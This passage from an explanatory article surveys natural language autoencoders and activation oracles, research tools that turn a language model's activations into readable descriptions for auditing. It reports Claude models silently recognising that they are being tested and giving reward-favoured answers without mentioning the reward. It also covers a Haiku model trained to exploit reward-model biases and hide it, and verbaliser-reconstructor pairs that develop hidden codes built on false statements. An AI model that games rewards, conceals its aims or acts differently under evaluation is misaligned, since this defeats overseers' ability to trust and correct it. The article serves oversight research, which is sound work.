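In the best-known example, given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with a line that ends in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, the NLA's description mentions a rabbit several times. But the description isn't a clean statement of a plan, because it predicts that a rabbit will appear while also wrongly saying that "rabbit" is the last word so far, and it quotes phrases that aren't in the text, such as "Wearing my white jacket".

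To test whether the model's representation of "rabbit" affected its rhyme, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, then added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When the addition was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. When the researchers instead replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme.

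Adding a vector associated with "mouse" might make that word more likely in any context, even if the model had no plan. Another experiment avoids this problem by using a system prompt with a formula that rewards even numbers, while the user asks for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions, then steered the model with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and original descriptions. This made the model choose odd numbers more often, but the effect is fragile and did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

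Šekrst and Geld give a weaker interpretation, in which steering with the edited description may have had the same effect as adding a line about the penalty to the prompt. If so, the experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn words into vectors that influence the model and that the state affects the model's choice, but it does not show that the state was a belief about reward. Both steering experiments test the reconstructor's translation from words to vectors at least as much as they test the accuracy of the original description.

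### What the descriptions bring out

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the NLAs in five settings where they could predict what an activation should contain. The NLAs for all three Claude models improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%. Any capable language model would probably score well on these tests if it could read the original text, so the tests are mainly useful for comparing one NLA with another.

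NLAs are more valuable when they reveal something the model hasn't written. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it switched languages, which led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data. They later confirmed this independently of the NLA by finding training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

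Safety researchers also want to know when a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't say so. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs of this awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. Anthropic reports that the rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations. The rate rose or fell as expected when researchers steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

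These results show that something in the activations distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld argue that this something could represent artificial prompts or benchmark formatting instead of a belief about being tested, since the experiments would affect both in the same way. In a test involving blackmail, the NLA also detected awareness of being tested less often than the model openly stated it, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 positions from each long response.

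NLAs also helped in a simulated audit. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit the known biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent with an NLA but no access to the training data identified this aim in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the altered model, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights and not from the activation it was reading. Such descriptions are still useful in an audit, where any clue helps, but a correct one isn't necessarily a translation of the activation.

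Bazzani and Mossing (2026) test hidden knowledge more directly in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify the period of a book, the age group of a blogger and the native language of an essay's author. They worded each question in 32 ways. With nearly every wording, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document itself. The activations evidently contained evidence that the model couldn't use when asked directly, although the verbaliser may have done some of the inference.

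Bazzani and Mossing also found that better reconstruction doesn't always make descriptions more useful. All their scores improved during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLA became worse at revealing a book's period and at naming the method behind an answer to a mathematics problem. They suggest that longer training may replace information auditors want with information that helps more with rebuilding the vector.

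### Rewording before reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French before reconstruction. Unlike Cunningham's paraphraser, this rewording was not used in training. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the losses didn't grow as training went on. Shortening a description to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered FVE much more, but those changes also remove ordinary information.

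Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a separate language model reword the descriptions from one released NLA. Rewording lowered the similarity score only 2.1% as much as substituting another activation's description would have. So the reconstructors in both studies relied very little on exact wording.

A false statement can still work as a code, and a faithful paraphrase will preserve the code. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for such codes in small synthetic worlds where the contents of every activation were known. The texts described stories or marketplaces by filling slots in a fixed template. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed codes, meaning that the reconstruction depended on false statements. One code used a slot whose value the model hadn't yet read, so the statement couldn't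 have described the activation.

Dingeto exposed the codes by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbaliser's output. In the slots that carried codes, the share of statements the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The new reconstructor still used true statements, so it wasn't simply worse at the job. These toy systems had begun with correct descriptions, which shows that text that starts out truthful may not stay that way. It is unclear whether the same would happen in a large language model, which has many more ordinary ways to express what it represents.

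### False descriptions that reconstruct well

Errors are common even when there is no sign of a code. When a text discussed Korean historical records, the description from the NLA for Opus 4.6 had the right subject but included a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training, and that claims about themes were more often true than claims about names, quotations and other details. They therefore read descriptions for their themes and trust a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions for several positions in the text.

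The reconstruction loss explains why such errors persist. If the verbaliser names the wrong Korean king, the reconstructor can still use the name to produce a vector for text about Korean court history, just as it could use a true statement about that theme. Consistent with this, deleting false but related claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. Deleting true claims harmed it more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

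Researchers in the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, a research training programme, tested how much the descriptions depend on Claude's initial guesses. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and 20,000 documents. In one experiment, Claude ended every description in the warm start with a call for the destruction of Carthage. The verbaliser learned to do the same, but reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it took up limited space without helping the reconstructor. When Claude instead expressed a love of Carthage throughout its descriptions, the share of descriptions mentioning the city fell to 0.6% within 200 steps.

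False statements that relate to the text were much harder to remove. In the main experiment, the researchers told Claude to make every statement false but keep it related to the passage. They called a claim "plausible" if it was objectively true of the text, such as that a passage about greyhounds concerns dogs. They avoided the word "true" because nobody could check the claims against the model's computation. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims about 1,000 new passages and could give partial credit.

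| Descriptions used in the warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one made plausible claims roughly eleven times as often as the other. Even with the normal start, reinforcement learning made the descriptions less plausible. This is the arbitrary-translator problem in a working system, where two very different ways of using English earn nearly the same reward.

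The false descriptions contained some truth. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which is especially useful for rebuilding an activation taken at that point. In a side experiment, the researchers kept only the paragraph about the end of the passage, and FVE still reached 0.67. They also suggest that Claude's false statements may have varied with the text in ways the reconstructor could learn to use.

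In response to a reader's question, one of the researchers tried a third starting point, training the verbaliser to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. It was bad at this at first, but after reinforcement learning FVE again reached 0.67. Its output imitated the original passages, often getting the subject or tone right but the details wrong. This was a quick trial, and the researcher hadn't examined it closely.

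The study is also limited by its use of a small, fairly old model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a fifth as many documents as the published configuration for that model. Larger models may do better. The researchers report that 64% of thematic claims from the NLA for Opus 4.6 were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about details. That NLA had a lower FVE (0.61), so reconstruction scores are a poor guide to truthfulness across models as well. The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, because different judges assessed different texts.

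Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for the same Qwen model. He changed each claim to a false alternative and measured the effect on a similarity score that runs from 0 for mismatched activations to 1 for perfect reconstruction. The original descriptions scored 0.84, and only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, since a control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Many of the details may also have been missing from the activations.

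Denamganaï distinguishes between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. The NLA's own reconstructor ranked an activation's description above descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it ranked the original description above a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. That result, from 35 cases with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, is about 1.5 standard errors above chance. The test also assumes that the original description was true, since if the claim was already false, neither version was correct.

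An experiment on competition mathematics raises the possibility that descriptions of a model's reasoning are partly guesses. Researchers applied three released NLAs to models that had to answer without writing any working. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate the descriptions after reading only the problem. A single imitation typically reconstructed the activation less well than the real description, but the best of ten did about as well. So a description can name a sensible method and reconstruct the activation without showing that the model used that method.

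Directly rewarding true claims helps to some extent. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps that rewarded claims a language model judge could verify from the text and penalised those it could show to be false. The descriptions became substantially more accurate but less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the model. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. The judge can check only claims about the text, so the improved accuracy may not extend to claims about what the model intends.

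### Answering questions about activations

Activation oracles, from December 2025, answer questions about activations instead of writing a general description. In one demonstration, Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* uses an oracle to find a secret word that a model hints at but never states. The oracles train on questions with known answers, classification, and predicting nearby text. *Activation Oracles* reports that, on all four main tasks, the best ones matched or exceeded earlier methods with access to a model's internals.

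Training on questions with known answers ties the words to facts more firmly than training on reconstruction does, but it only works for questions whose answers researchers can obtain. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that released oracles often gave answers too vague to test, and confidently wrong ones when pressed for details. Some apparent successes came from recovering nearby text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reported modest improvements from better training data.

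An oracle can also take its answer from the question. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can build a convincing reply around the word "Russian". An NLA gets no such hint, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to its unprompted mention of Russian. They converted NLAs into oracles and found that simply rewording a question could shift scores by 10% in either direction.

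Predictive Concept Decoders, also from December 2025, restrict the translator by passing the activation through a small set of active concepts, learned during training, before a language model answers. Researchers can inspect the concepts used for each answer, although someone still has to work out what they mean. Like NLAs and activation oracles, the method interprets activations without training the original model to express them.

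### Training the model that is being read

Dingeto also changed the model itself, which is more directly relevant to Bricman's proposal. He added a loss that pulled the model's hidden states towards their own reconstructions, much like Bricman's distance term. At every strength of this loss he tried, the states lost information about the texts, and even newly trained probes couldn't recover it. The model still predicted text as well as before.

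This can happen because a reconstruction omits some of the original state. Suppose two states of the cup robot differ only in whether the cup has a crack, and the reconstruction is the same for both. Pulling each state towards that reconstruction brings the two together, so the robot gradually stops representing the crack. The round trip becomes more accurate because the state contains less to describe. Dingeto explains the loss in terms of what a probe can recover, so a version that goes through text might behave differently. A task that depends on the crack would also help preserve that information.

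His alternative, RECAP, trains the model to keep chosen facts easy to decode:

L = L_language + w·L_facts

Small linear layers read the hidden state and predict the facts, and their errors also train the model. These layers output labels rather than sentences. In the synthetic worlds, new verbalisers trained on the resulting activations stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. Training the model this way raised its language loss by 0.001.

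The benefit was smaller in Pythia-160M, a pretrained language model with 160 million parameters. With 64 chosen words, a new probe ranked a case where a word was present above one where it was absent 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% without RECAP. A new verbaliser reported the chosen content correctly in only 44% to 46% of cases, compared with almost none without RECAP. A simple decoder can evidently read information that a language model doesn't reliably put into words.

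The probe can still check what the verbaliser writes. Dingeto used an adversary that edited descriptions to make false claims while getting high reconstruction scores, and the edits removed about 87% of the penalty for lying. A probe that read the RECAP-trained activation directly still scored true claims above false ones 95% of the time, compared with 51% without RECAP, which is about chance. The probe can check only facts that designers chose before training. If they train the cup robot so that the water level and the carpet stay decodable but forget the crack, the probe can't show whether a claim that the cup is intact is true.
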